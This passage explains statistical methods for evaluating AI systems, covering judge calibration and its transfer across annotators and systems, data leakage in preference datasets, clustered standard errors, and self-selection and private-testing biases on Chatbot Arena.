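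*Causal Judge Evaluation*, by Landesberg and Narayan, proposes a rival to Rogan-Gladen but confirms Rogan-Gladen's advantage on real votes. Their method is a form of conditional calibration, which learns which label to expect at each level of the judge's score. On Arena preference pairs, they varied the share of positive labels in the calibration set and kept it at about 0.51 in the test set. The average bias of Rogan-Gladen stayed below 0.007, while their own method was 0.14 too low with a calibration share of 0.30 and 0.14 too high with 0.70. When the shares matched, however, their method's typical error was 0.009, compared with 0.032 for Rogan-Gladen. Their method uses the judge's full score, where Rogan-Gladen uses only pass or fail, and it avoids dividing by a small number. An evaluator who controls the calibration sample may reasonably prefer it.

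### When different people decide what is good

A judge's sensitivity and specificity are measured against a particular set of human labels. Both can therefore change if different people supply the labels, even when the judge, prompts and answers stay the same.

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example calibrates its judge on developers' labels, which give specificity 0.7 and sensitivity 0.9. The judge passes 60% of a chatbot's answers, so the corrected share of good answers is 0.5. Against patients' labels, the same judge has specificity 0.6 and sensitivity 0.7. The pass rate is then 0.3θ + 0.4, and a pass rate of 0.6 means

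θ = (0.6 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 0.667.

Two thirds of the answers are good by the patients' standard. These figures are possible even if patients and developers agree on five answers in six. The other corrections in the table would fail in the same way, because they all give 0.5 when calibrated on developers' labels for these answers.

The claim of robustness to distribution shift therefore covers changes in how many answers are good, but not changes in who judges them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they treat human evaluation as the ground truth and assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. They suggest that when preferences are subjective, the estimand may have to be a distribution over human judgments.

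*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also suggests estimating separate error rates for groups of examples, such as short and long answers, then correcting each group and averaging the results. Its conference poster gives the formula. The same could be done for groups of annotators, but only if every group has labelled some calibration answers and the evaluator knows each group's share of the target population, so a hospital with no labels from patients can't use this method.

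### Sharing one calibration between systems

The judge's error rates can also change while the annotators stay the same. Suppose half of an old system's bad answers contain obvious mistakes, which the judge catches 90% of the time, and half contain subtle ones, which it catches 50% of the time. The judge's specificity is then 0.7. If a new system makes only subtle mistakes, specificity falls to 0.5. With θ = 0.5 and sensitivity still 0.9, the judge passes 70% of the new answers, and correcting with the old calibration gives an estimate of 0.667 for θ.

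Fiedler studied this problem for comparisons between systems, where reusing one calibration set is tempting because it saves labels. The analysis uses Youden's J, equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is also the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula. If an evaluator applies system B's error rates to system A, the estimate for A has a bias of

[ θ_A Δq₁ − (1 − θ_A) Δq₀ ] / J_B,

where θ_A is A's true share of good answers, and Δq₁ and Δq₀ are A's sensitivity and specificity minus B's. A low J magnifies any mismatch. A judge with J = 0.2 turns the same mismatch into three times as much bias as one with J = 0.6.

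Fiedler tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two judges assessed the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without seeing the final answer. Fiedler used one third of the questions for calibration. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Biology (truth: +4.8) | Mathematics (truth: +0.3) |
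|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the shared correction ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence, and its estimate was further from the truth than the raw scores. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overestimated the difference between them, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value. The measured J may be too low, because the true label records whether the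 final answer was right, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning was sufficient. Even so, disagreement between people did not cause the failure, since an answer key supplied the labels.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference between them, ΔJ, before trusting a corrected comparison. If J is low, the correction will be unstable. If ΔJ is clearly different from zero, the systems should not share a calibration. In biology, ΔJ was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, which was clear evidence against sharing a calibration. In mathematics, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction still showed a clear advantage for Qwen over a model with which it was practically tied.

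ΔJ can also be exactly zero when the bias is large. If specificity is 0.1 higher for system A than for B and sensitivity is 0.1 lower, J is the same for both, but at J = 0.6 the formula gives a bias of −0.17. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is safer, and Fiedler's checklist includes reporting both.

All of these diagnostics need labelled answers from every system, so evaluators must do much of the labelling that a shared calibration would avoid. The biology figures come from about 239 questions per model, and the interval for ΔJ was still 0.33 wide. The labelled set must also contain enough positive and negative labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), specificity for a film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the catalogue's four corrected rates were below zero. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026),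 48 calibration rows per experimental condition were too few to show a difference after correction. A larger sample would have narrowed the interval, but the evaluators would still have had to assume that error rates from the labelled rows applied to the test data.

### Testing whether a calibration carries over

*Causal Judge Evaluation* checks that assumption directly. Let s be the judge's score for an answer, y the human label and g(s) the label that the calibration predicts from the score. The residual is y − g(s). For any new system,

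true average − estimated average = average of y − g(s).

The average residual equals the bias, so the evaluator checks for bias by labeling a small random sample of the new system's answers and testing whether their average residual is zero. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per system.

They tried the test on 4,961 Arena prompts with five versions of a chatbot, using GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. The calibration came from a standard Llama 3.3 70B set-up and carried over to a rerun of that set-up, a version with a different system prompt and a larger Llama model. It failed for a version that deliberately gave unhelpful answers, where the average residual was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate experiment on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own answers by 0.065. The labels in the Arena experiment came from GPT-5, a more expensive model, so the results show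 that the test can detect a changed relationship between two AI judges, but not how often a calibration against human labels carries over.

The same test can detect a change of annotators if the new labels come from the intended population. In the hospital example, developers' labels predict that 75% of passed answers and 12.5% of failed answers are good. Patients consider 78% of the passed answers and 50% of the failed ones good, so the average residual is 0.167. With one label from each of 100 patients, its standard error would be about 0.05, small enough for the test to detect the difference. Another 100 labels from developers would not reveal this difference.

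A sample of that size would usually miss a bias of 0.05, so passing the test doesn't prove the calibration is accurate. The average can also hide errors that cancel, for example if the judge overrates long answers as much as it underrates short ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking residuals within ten bands of the score, and separately for subgroups when fairness matters, though each extra check needs more labels.

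### Reweighting when only the texts are available

Evaluators sometimes have the new prompts and answers but no human labels for them. They can then reweight the calibration set to resemble the new texts. Each calibration example x gets the weight

w(x) = probability of x in the test data / probability of x in the calibration data.

If code questions make up 20% of the calibration set and 40% of the test set, each code question in the calibration set gets double weight. This weighting works under covariate shift, where the mix of texts changes but the human label and the judge's error for a given text don't. Conformal methods can use the weights to restore the coverage of their intervals when calibration and test examples are no longer exchangeable.

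The ratio is hard to estimate for whole texts because they differ in so many ways. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, analyses this problem as "information overload". To illustrate one way this can happen, suppose texts have 20 independent yes-or-no features, each present in 50% of calibration texts and 70% of test texts. Even with the exact ratios, a few calibration examples receive very large weights, so 200 examples provide only as much information as about 10 equally weighted ones. If only one feature affects the judge's errors, weighting on that feature alone leaves the equivalent of about 172.

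The paper's method, Robust Weighted Conformal Inference, follows a similar idea. It converts each text into a smaller set of variables that explain the judge's errors and computes the weights from them. In the paper's experiments, the method's coverage was closer to the target than that of other calibration methods when the evaluated model, the way of responding or the topic changed. The guarantee depends on those variables capturing whatever makes the judge err.

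Reweighting cannot correct for a change of annotators. If developers and patients read identical prompts and answers, every weight is 1 and the hospital's estimate stays at 0.5.

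## Splitting preference data whose rows are related

When a random split puts rows that share a pair, a prompt or an annotator in both the training and test sets, a model can score well by repeating what it learned from the related training rows. Related rows also make the usual error bars too narrow. A grouped split, which keeps all related rows in the same set, prevents the inflated scores but doesn't correct the error bars.

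### Training rows in the test set

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two earlier versions of the same study. Kirin asked whether a language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes as it reads a text, show which of two replies a person preferred. The data came from HH-RLHF, where both replies in a pair continue the same conversation. Kirin trained small classifiers, called probes, on the hidden states of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs its layers four times for every token.

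One probe works on the difference between the two replies. Let Δ be the hidden state of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one. The probe computes w·Δ, where w is a list of learned weights, and it is right if the result is positive. Version 1 of the study made two rows from every pair, +Δ and −Δ, and then split the rows at random. The test set therefore contained exact negations of training rows. Since

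w·(−Δ) = −(w·Δ),

a probe that fits the training row automatically gets its mirror image right. The reported accuracy was 84.5%, and much of it came from rows the probe had in effect already seen.

Version 2 split the data by pair, and accuracy fell to 56.5%. An unrelated truncation problem made that figure too low. The software cut long conversations to 384 tokens by removing the end, which is the only place where the two conversations in an HH-RLHF pair differ. In 649 of the 8,000 test pairs, this made the two inputs identical, so the probe's score was exactly zero and the scoring rule counted the pair as an error. On the other 7,351 pairs, the probe was right 61.5% of the time. In version 3, Kirin kept the end of each conversation and gave ties half a point.

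| Probe | Version 1: split by row | Version 2: split by pair, ends cut off | Version 3: split by pair, ends kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between two replies | 84.5% | 56.5% | 60.6% |
| One reply at a time | 21.75% | 54.2% | 54.3% |

The figures for versions 2 and 3 use the states from all four passes through the layers. Using only the last pass, as version 1 did for the difference probe, gives 61.5% and 54.9% for version 3.

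The same leak pushed the other probe, which labels a single reply as preferred or rejected, far below chance. Version 1 assigned the two replies of a pair to training or test independently, so 74% of test replies had their partner in the training set. Partners share a conversation, so their hidden states are similar, but their labels are opposite. The probe learned to associate features of the conversation with the training reply's label, then tended to give the test reply the same label, which was always wrong. If it was right on 55% of the replies without a partner in training, it must have been right on only about 10% of the others.

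Version 1 presented the 63-point gap between the probes as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. When Kirin trained both probes on the same features and had them rank the same pairs, the gap was 0.7 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 1.7. The leak had produced a scientific finding as well as an inflated score, and a result well below chance should have aroused as much suspicion as one that was too good. (Version 1's best-known figure, 95.2% for a larger classifier, had a different fault: the test always showed the preferred reply first.)

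Kirin's remedy is to split the data by the unit that generates the rows and check that no unit appears in more than one part.

### Shared prompts and annotators in MultiPref

A split by pair can still put the same prompt in both the training and test sets. MultiPref, a public preference dataset, has 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts, with four votes per comparison from a pool of 227 annotators. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used it to test a way of training reward models on how strongly people prefer an answer. After dropping comparisons with very long texts, they reshuffled the remaining 9,846 for each of 30 runs and set aside 2,000 for testing. They shuffled comparisons individually, which doesn't keep those with the same prompt together.

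The overlap is probably large. MultiPref has almost two comparisons per prompt on average. If every prompt had exactly two, each test comparison would have one partner among the 9,845 other comparisons. Since 7,846 of those are in the training set, the probability that the partner is there would be about 80%. The length filter removed about 6% of comparisons, including some partners, which lowers the estimate to around 75%. An uneven distribution of comparisons across prompts would lower it further. For example, if a third of the prompts had four comparisons and the rest had one, about 65% of test comparisons would share a prompt with the training set.

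Nearly all the annotators also appear in both the training and test sets. For training, Kaufmann and colleagues drew one of the four votes at random and ignored ties, which leaves roughly 25 training votes per annotator. The test labels are majority votes from the same pool of people. The test accuracy therefore measures performance on new comparisons, but mostly with prompts and annotators that also appear in the training data.

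The overlap matters if someone uses the accuracy to predict performance on new prompts or new people. It matters less when comparing methods, because every method gets the same splits. If the overlap adds two points to each method's score, the difference between them doesn't change. But the comparison is biased if one method gains more from the overlap than another, for instance because it memorises more.

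MultiPref results offer some evidence that shared prompts did not strongly reward memorising. Training a standard reward model for a third pass through the data, which gives it more opportunity to memorise, lowered its MultiPref accuracy from 74.2% to 70.9%. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Their main method, which uses agreement between annotators as a sign of strength, beat the standard model on both tests, by 3.0 points on RewardBench 2. But a control version trained on random strength rankings beat the standard model by 1.3 points on MultiPref and lost to it by 4.9 on RewardBench 2. The reversal need not come from shared prompts, since the two tests also differ in their tasks and labels, but a claim that the control is better, based only on the shuffled MultiPref split, would not have held on RewardBench 2.

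### Choosing what to keep together

The right grouping depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

| The result should hold for | Keep together all rows with the same | Training and test still share |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs | Pair | Prompts, annotators, systems |
| New prompts | Prompt | Annotators, systems |
| New annotators | Annotator | Prompts, systems |
| New systems | System | Prompts, annotators |

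Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, split their data to test models on new prompts. They trained models to predict human preferences in 42 tasks, from votes on short stories to the acceptance of academic papers, and divided the data into training, validation and test sets by context, such as the prompt or question. Otherwise, a model could have learned which kind of answer won on a particular question and then been tested on the same question.

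Testing on new systems means discarding data, because some comparisons pair a training system with a test system. Suppose an evaluator divides 20 systems into ten for training and ten for testing, and the data covers all 190 possible pairings equally. In 100 of those pairings, the two systems are on opposite sides of the split, so more than half the data can't be used in either set. Testing on new prompts and new annotators together also discards data. An evaluator who holds out 20% of each can train on 64% of the rows and test on 4%. The other 32% combine a new prompt with a familiar annotator, or the reverse, and must be discarded.

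Some tests need the same pair on both sides of the split, because their purpose is to measure how well some annotators' labels predict another annotator's view of that pair. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses HelpSteer3, where several annotators judged the same pairs. It holds out one annotator's vote and tests whether the strength of preference in the other labels predicts agreement with it. On the training part of the dataset, the correlation was 0.30 over 57,566 votes.

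### Training data that overlaps with RewardBench

Even if an evaluator groups the related rows of a dataset correctly, there can still be a leak if the training data came from elsewhere. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) described a training set of about 80,000 preference pairs and two reward models, one of which led the RewardBench leaderboard. RewardBench's maintainers then warned them that about 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. Nobody had knowingly copied the prompts, but a language model had generated that part of the training set, and the maintainers suspected that this model had been trained on the benchmark's prompts.

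A script that looks for shared word sequences flagged 5,402 prompts in the Skywork data that matched 673 prompts in RewardBench. Another popular collection, Preference 700K, had 15,349 flagged prompts matching 800 in RewardBench. Liu and colleagues removed the flagged pairs from the machine-generated part of the Skywork data. This cut the number of flagged Skywork prompts by over 90%, to 445, but the number of matching RewardBench prompts fell by less than a third, to 460.

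Both models scored higher after retraining on the cleaned data, although contamination would normally raise a score. The larger model rose from 93.8 to 94.3 and the smaller one from 92.5 to 93.1. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with those in RewardBench. The retraining also used a validation set to decide when to stop, so the cleaning may not explain the whole change. A further run without any of the matching prompts gave almost the same scores.

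In Kirin's study of HH-RLHF, the leaked rows included their labels and changed one probe's result by 23 points. In the Skywork data, by contrast, the matches were between prompts, and another reward model had chosen the preferred answers in the part that Liu and colleagues cleaned. A shared prompt is little help in predicting the test label if its training label is unrelated to the test label or contradicts it. Other overlaps may still be harmful, and Liu and colleagues were unsure whether later versions' even higher scores, up to 96.8, reflected better reward models or overfitting to the benchmark.

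RewardBench 2, released in 2025, raises a different problem of independence because AI models supplied the labels for several of its categories. Its factuality labels, for example, came from a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude. Testing AI judges from those model families against such labels would partly measure their agreement with themselves. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges, used the original RewardBench for this reason.

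### Testing on other preference datasets

Evaluators can avoid most shared rows by testing on a dataset that someone else collected. Le and colleagues did this in May 2026 with three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. As in the earlier HelpSteer3 example, they trained "student" reward models on a weaker teacher's labels, using four training methods and two model families.

Their accuracy tables contain 29 students that beat their teacher on held-out data from their own dataset. Each was also tested on two other datasets, which makes 58 tests. The students beat the teacher in 50 of these, tied in one and did worse in seven, so the gains usually carried over to other datasets. However, many of the differences are under two points, and results often varied by half a point or more between training runs. The losses could also be large. One student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF,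 a safety dataset, beat its teacher by 3.4 points on its own test set but trailed it by 8.5 on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

Absolute accuracy is a harder test. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 79.3% on HelpSteer3's test set and 61.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The same model scored 72.6% on Anthropic's data when trained on that dataset instead. Across all such tests, training on a different dataset lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 points compared with training on the target dataset. Replacing the original labels with a teacher's lowered it by only another 1.2 points under the simplest training method.

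A model can also score higher on a dataset it wasn't trained on. A Llama model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness labels reached 72.5% accuracy on its own test set but 92.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF, higher than the 89.3% scored there by the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Accuracy depends heavily on how clear-cut a dataset's pairs are, so a change between datasets is hard to interpret without a model trained on the target data for comparison.

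These tests don't show how much a change of annotators contributes. HelpSteer3 prompts average 565 tokens, compared with 162 in Anthropic's helpfulness data, and the preferred answers average 389 tokens compared with 56. The labels also differ. Anthropic's annotators made a simple choice, HelpSteer3 has graded preferences from several people, and UltraFeedback, the third helpfulness dataset, takes its labels from GPT-4. Le and colleagues call this a compound shift and don't separate its parts. To isolate the effect of the annotators, researchers would need new people to label the same pairs.

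### The design effect

A test set that shares nothing with the training data can still contain many votes from the same person, as with the hospital's panel of ten patients. The amount of information lost depends on how strongly each person's votes are correlated.

Suppose each annotator gives m votes, every vote has variance σ², and any two votes by the same annotator have correlation ρ. The average of one annotator's votes then has variance

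(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the votes were independent, it would be σ²/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a standard quantity in survey statistics. Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent votes that would be equally informative.

For 10,000 votes from 500 people, m is 20. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the votes carry as much information as about 3,450 independent ones. When the two systems are evenly matched, the half-width of the 95% interval grows from 0.98 to 1.67 percentage points. Even at a correlation of 0.1, annotators differ considerably. Their personal rates of choosing system A vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

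More votes from the same people help only a little. Doubling the votes to 20,000 raises the effective sample size to about 4,080, and further votes from these 500 people cannot raise it above 5,000. Collecting the original 10,000 votes from 1,000 people, ten each, raises it to about 5,260. The same reasoning applies to the Hoeffding interval, which requires the number of independent pairs.

AI judges' votes are also correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes on RewardBench and three datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. By the formula above, getting two effective votes from nine judges implies a correlation of about 0.44. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation.

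The value of ρ depends on the outcome and on the grouping. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven annotators compare stories written with and without reasoning by the model. Each of the 18 results used 140 votes, one from each annotator on each of 20 pairs of stories. For overall preference, votes on the same pair had a correlation of 0.03, so grouping by pair gives a design effect of only 1 + 6 × 0.03 = 1.18. But some annotators consistently favoured the stories written with reasoning, which affected all 20 of their votes. Ten of the 18 intervals excluded an even split when the analysis allowed for shared pairs alone, but only five did when it also allowed for shared annotators.

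### Clustered standard errors

The design effect formula assumes groups of equal size and a known correlation. Clustered standard errors need neither, because they use the observed scores directly. Miller gives the formula for benchmark questions, and it works the same way for votes. Let sᵢ be the score on row i, s̄ the average over all n rows, and SE the ordinary standard error. Then

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

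where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different rows i and j in the same group. If two votes by one annotator both lie above the average, or both below it, their product is positive and the standard error grows. If the votes within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains.

If 100 annotators cast ten votes each, and half of them always choose A while the other half always choose B, the average is 0.5 and every deviation is 0.5 in size. SE² is then 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025. Each annotator contributes 90 products of 0.25, so the sum over all 100 is 2,250, and dividing by 1,000² gives 0.00225. Adding this to SE² gives 0.0025. The clustered standard error is the square root of that, 0.05, the same as for 100 independent votes.

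Real groups fall between these extremes. Clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, and Miller also computed its effect on two other benchmarks. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per reading passage, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. The within-group correlations calculated from the design effect are roughly 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H.

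Preference data usually has two groupings at once, by prompt and by annotator. A common extension computes the clustered variance for each grouping, adds the two and subtracts the variance for rows that share both. If no annotator judged the same prompt twice, this becomes

SE² = SE²(by annotator) + SE²(by prompt) − SE²(ordinary).

The method needs many groups, preferably dozens. With seven annotators, as in the story study, the estimate of how much people differ is very uncertain, and seven people are too few to be a reliable sample of readers, whichever formula is used.

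Dependence can also make a comparison more precise. When two systems or judges are evaluated on the same rows, Miller recommends computing the difference in score on each row and then the standard error of those differences, clustered if necessary. Rows that are hard for both then no longer add noise. Kirin's two probes each had an interval of about ±1.1 points. Treating them as independent would give an interval of about ±1.5 points for their difference, but the paired calculation on the same 8,000 pairs gave about ±0.95.

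## Chatbot Arena: volunteer voters whose standards change

Standard errors can account for several votes from one person, but not for differences between people who vote and people who don't. This is a particular problem for Chatbot Arena, a widely cited leaderboard whose volunteers decide whether to vote and what to ask. Its ranking therefore describes these volunteers' preferences on their own prompts, and collecting more votes makes it more precise without making the voters more representative.

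The voters' standards also rose over time. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they rejected both answers from the same unchanged models more and more often. Their choices between the two answers showed no trend in 2024.

### How a vote arises

The site opened in April 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

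Visitors write any prompt and can continue the conversation before they vote for one of the two answers or choose "tie" or "both are bad". They learn the models' names only after voting. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024, and that 77% of the conversations were in English.

The platform chooses which models to pair, and its rule has changed several times. Chiang and colleagues proposed favouring the pairs for which another vote would narrow the confidence interval most. In their simulation, this reached a given precision with 4,400 votes, compared with 6,800 under random pairing. An earlier LMArena policy gave a new model a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, then 1, while the top ten models had a weight of 3. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* usually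 gives public models equal chances of being chosen, with increases for new and leading ones.

The source of the votes has changed too. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the rankings have included votes from ordinary chats since May 2026. The site turns these chats into comparisons partway through. They have longer and harder prompts and involve more coding. The new votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added terms to its statistical model to correct for both biases.

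### From votes to ranks

The leaderboard uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a single score and derives the probability of a win from the difference between two scores. On the Elo scale, which chess players use,

Pr[ A beats B ] = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400)),

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models don't need to have met, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them.

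A single score per model can't describe every pattern of preferences. Suppose voters prefer model A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 60% to 40%. The models tie if all three pairs count equally. But if every vote counts equally and A meets B far more often than either meets C, A comes first, C second and B last. Arena therefore gives less weight to comparisons that appear often. Chiang and colleagues point out that the scores still have valid confidence intervals when the Bradley-Terry formula is only approximately true, if the standard errors allow for the approximation.

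Arena also gives each model a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank consistent with the confidence intervals. If two models' intervals lie entirely above a given model's interval and three others overlap it, the model's rank spread is 3 to 6. LMArena published the ranking code as an open-source package, so outsiders can repeat the calculation on the votes the company releases.

### What the ranking assumes

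Chatbot Arena states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities the platform uses. This is reasonable for the choice of models, because the platform records how often it showed each pair. But the probability that each person would visit and vote is unknown, so reweighting can't correct for self-selection in the same way.

The confidence intervals are also valid only if the votes on each pair are independent draws from one distribution. Repeat voters make the votes less independent, as in the hospital's panel of ten patients, although the random choice of models spreads the effect over many pairs. The distribution changes whenever the site attracts new visitors, adds a source of votes or filters out more votes. Reweighting by pair doesn't correct for these changes if one pair's votes come mostly from last year and another's from last month.

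The ranking describes AI users in general only if the voters and their prompts are also representative of those users and their prompts in whatever affects preferences. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers and warned that prompts typed into a chat website may differ from those in professional use.

To check the quality of the votes, two graduate students at Berkeley re-labelled samples of 160 comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models, using a search engine to check facts. They agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases, and with each other in 79% to 90%. Both the students and the original voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo, but against Llama-2-13B it won 81.2% of the visitors' votes and 89.4% of one expert's, a difference equivalent to about 116 Elo points. The check suggests that most visitors voted sensibly, but two experts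 from one university can't show how the wider public would vote.

Filtering votes can itself make the sample less representative. Chiang and colleagues tested whether a user's votes were exchangeable with earlier votes on the same pairs, and flagged users whose votes looked unlikely to be. In a trial with 25 abnormal users and 25 normal ones, they flagged 14 users, 13 of whom were abnormal, and missed the other 12 abnormal users. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Such a filter catches people who vote at random, but it could also exclude people with sincere but unusual tastes.

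### Why more votes do not cure self-selection

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave an exact formula for the error of a non-random sample. Suppose n people vote out of a population of N, and let f = n/N. For each person in the population, let Y be 1 if they prefer model A to model B and 0 otherwise, and let R be 1 if they vote and 0 otherwise. Let σ be the standard deviation of Y, and ρ the correlation between R and Y over the whole population. Then

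voters' average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The formula follows from the definition of covariance. The voters' average is the population average of R × Y divided by f, so the difference on the left equals the covariance of R and Y divided by f. R has standard deviation √(f(1 − f)), so the covariance is ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the result.

Suppose one million of a billion users vote, and the correlation between voting and preferring A is 0.005. The square root is then about 31.6. If the billion users are evenly split, σ is 0.5 and the error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5 = 0.079. The voters favour A by 57.9% to 42.1%, which would put A about 55 Elo points ahead of a model that the population likes equally well. The usual 95% interval would be only ±0.1 percentage points.

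A simple random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m. This equals the error above when

m = f / ((1 − f)ρ²) = 0.001 / (0.999 × 0.000025) ≈ 40.

The million votes are therefore as informative as a random sample of about 40 people. The correlation of 0.005 is an assumption. Measuring it would require the preferences of people who don't vote, and the correlation would probably differ between pairs of models.

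A correlation of 0.005 is far larger than the roughly 0.00003 typical of a random sample from a billion people. It means that 1.16 in every thousand people who prefer A vote, compared with 0.84 in every thousand who prefer B. Suppose the site now becomes ten times as popular with both groups. It has ten million votes, but 57.9% of them still favour A. The correlation has risen to 0.016, and the result is still only as accurate as a random sample of about 40 people, because growth reduces the error only if it makes the voters more representative of the population.

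### Private tests and unequal sampling

Developers also influence what the leaderboard shows. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers could test several model versions privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.

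Choosing the highest score introduces bias because each score is partly luck. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points too high. With 27 versions, it will be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. This difference is a good example of luck because it was well within the copies' confidence intervals. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

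The size of the advantage from testing several versions of a model is disputed. In one passage, *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but in another it gives about 50 points from twenty. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the 100-point figure as unrelated to the real leaderboard. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, adds that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution, so its result depended entirely on the spread the researchers chose. With identical submissions, the gain was negligible even after 50 tests.

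The two sides are partly describing different situations. Identical versions get different scores only by luck, and the differences shrink as votes accumulate. Versions that really differ can produce a large gain, but the winner is the one that Arena's visitors like best. The developer has fitted the model to those visitors, and other users may not share their preference.

LMArena also replied that it publishes only the score of the model that a developer releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that companies could test dozens of versions and release the one that scored highest. The current policy still allows developers to test several versions privately, but it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. This helps because any luck in the private test doesn't carry over to the new votes.

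Some models also appeared much more often than others. Singh and colleagues found that Google's and OpenAI's most frequently shown models took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for the share of comparisons that involved open models, and gave 40.9%. Most of the difference depends on whether "open" includes models with only their weights published. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, or 38.6% together.

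Reweighting can correct the scores for unequal sampling, but developers whose models appear more often still collect more of the visitors' prompts. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. A high rank may partly reflect training on the kinds of prompts that Arena's visitors write.

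Dropping a handful of votes can also change which model ranks first, as Huang, Shen, Wei and Broderick showed in 2026. For example, if two leading models are nearly tied, with A having beaten B 1,003 times and lost 997 times, removing seven of A's wins puts B ahead. Removing seven votes at random would rarely change the order. But a lead that small is weak evidence that people prefer A, and Arena's rank spread would show the two models as tied.

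### A government arena with the same problem

The French government runs a similar site, mainly for French speakers. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site collected more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026. About 89% of the data is in French.

Visitors still select themselves. Termignon and colleagues say that visitors tend to be interested in AI or digital tools already, and that outreach through schools and universities reinforces this. Science, technology and education account for about 32% of the prompt topics. Because the site may publish any prompt, people are often reluctant to ask about confidential work, so the votes are less informative about professional use.

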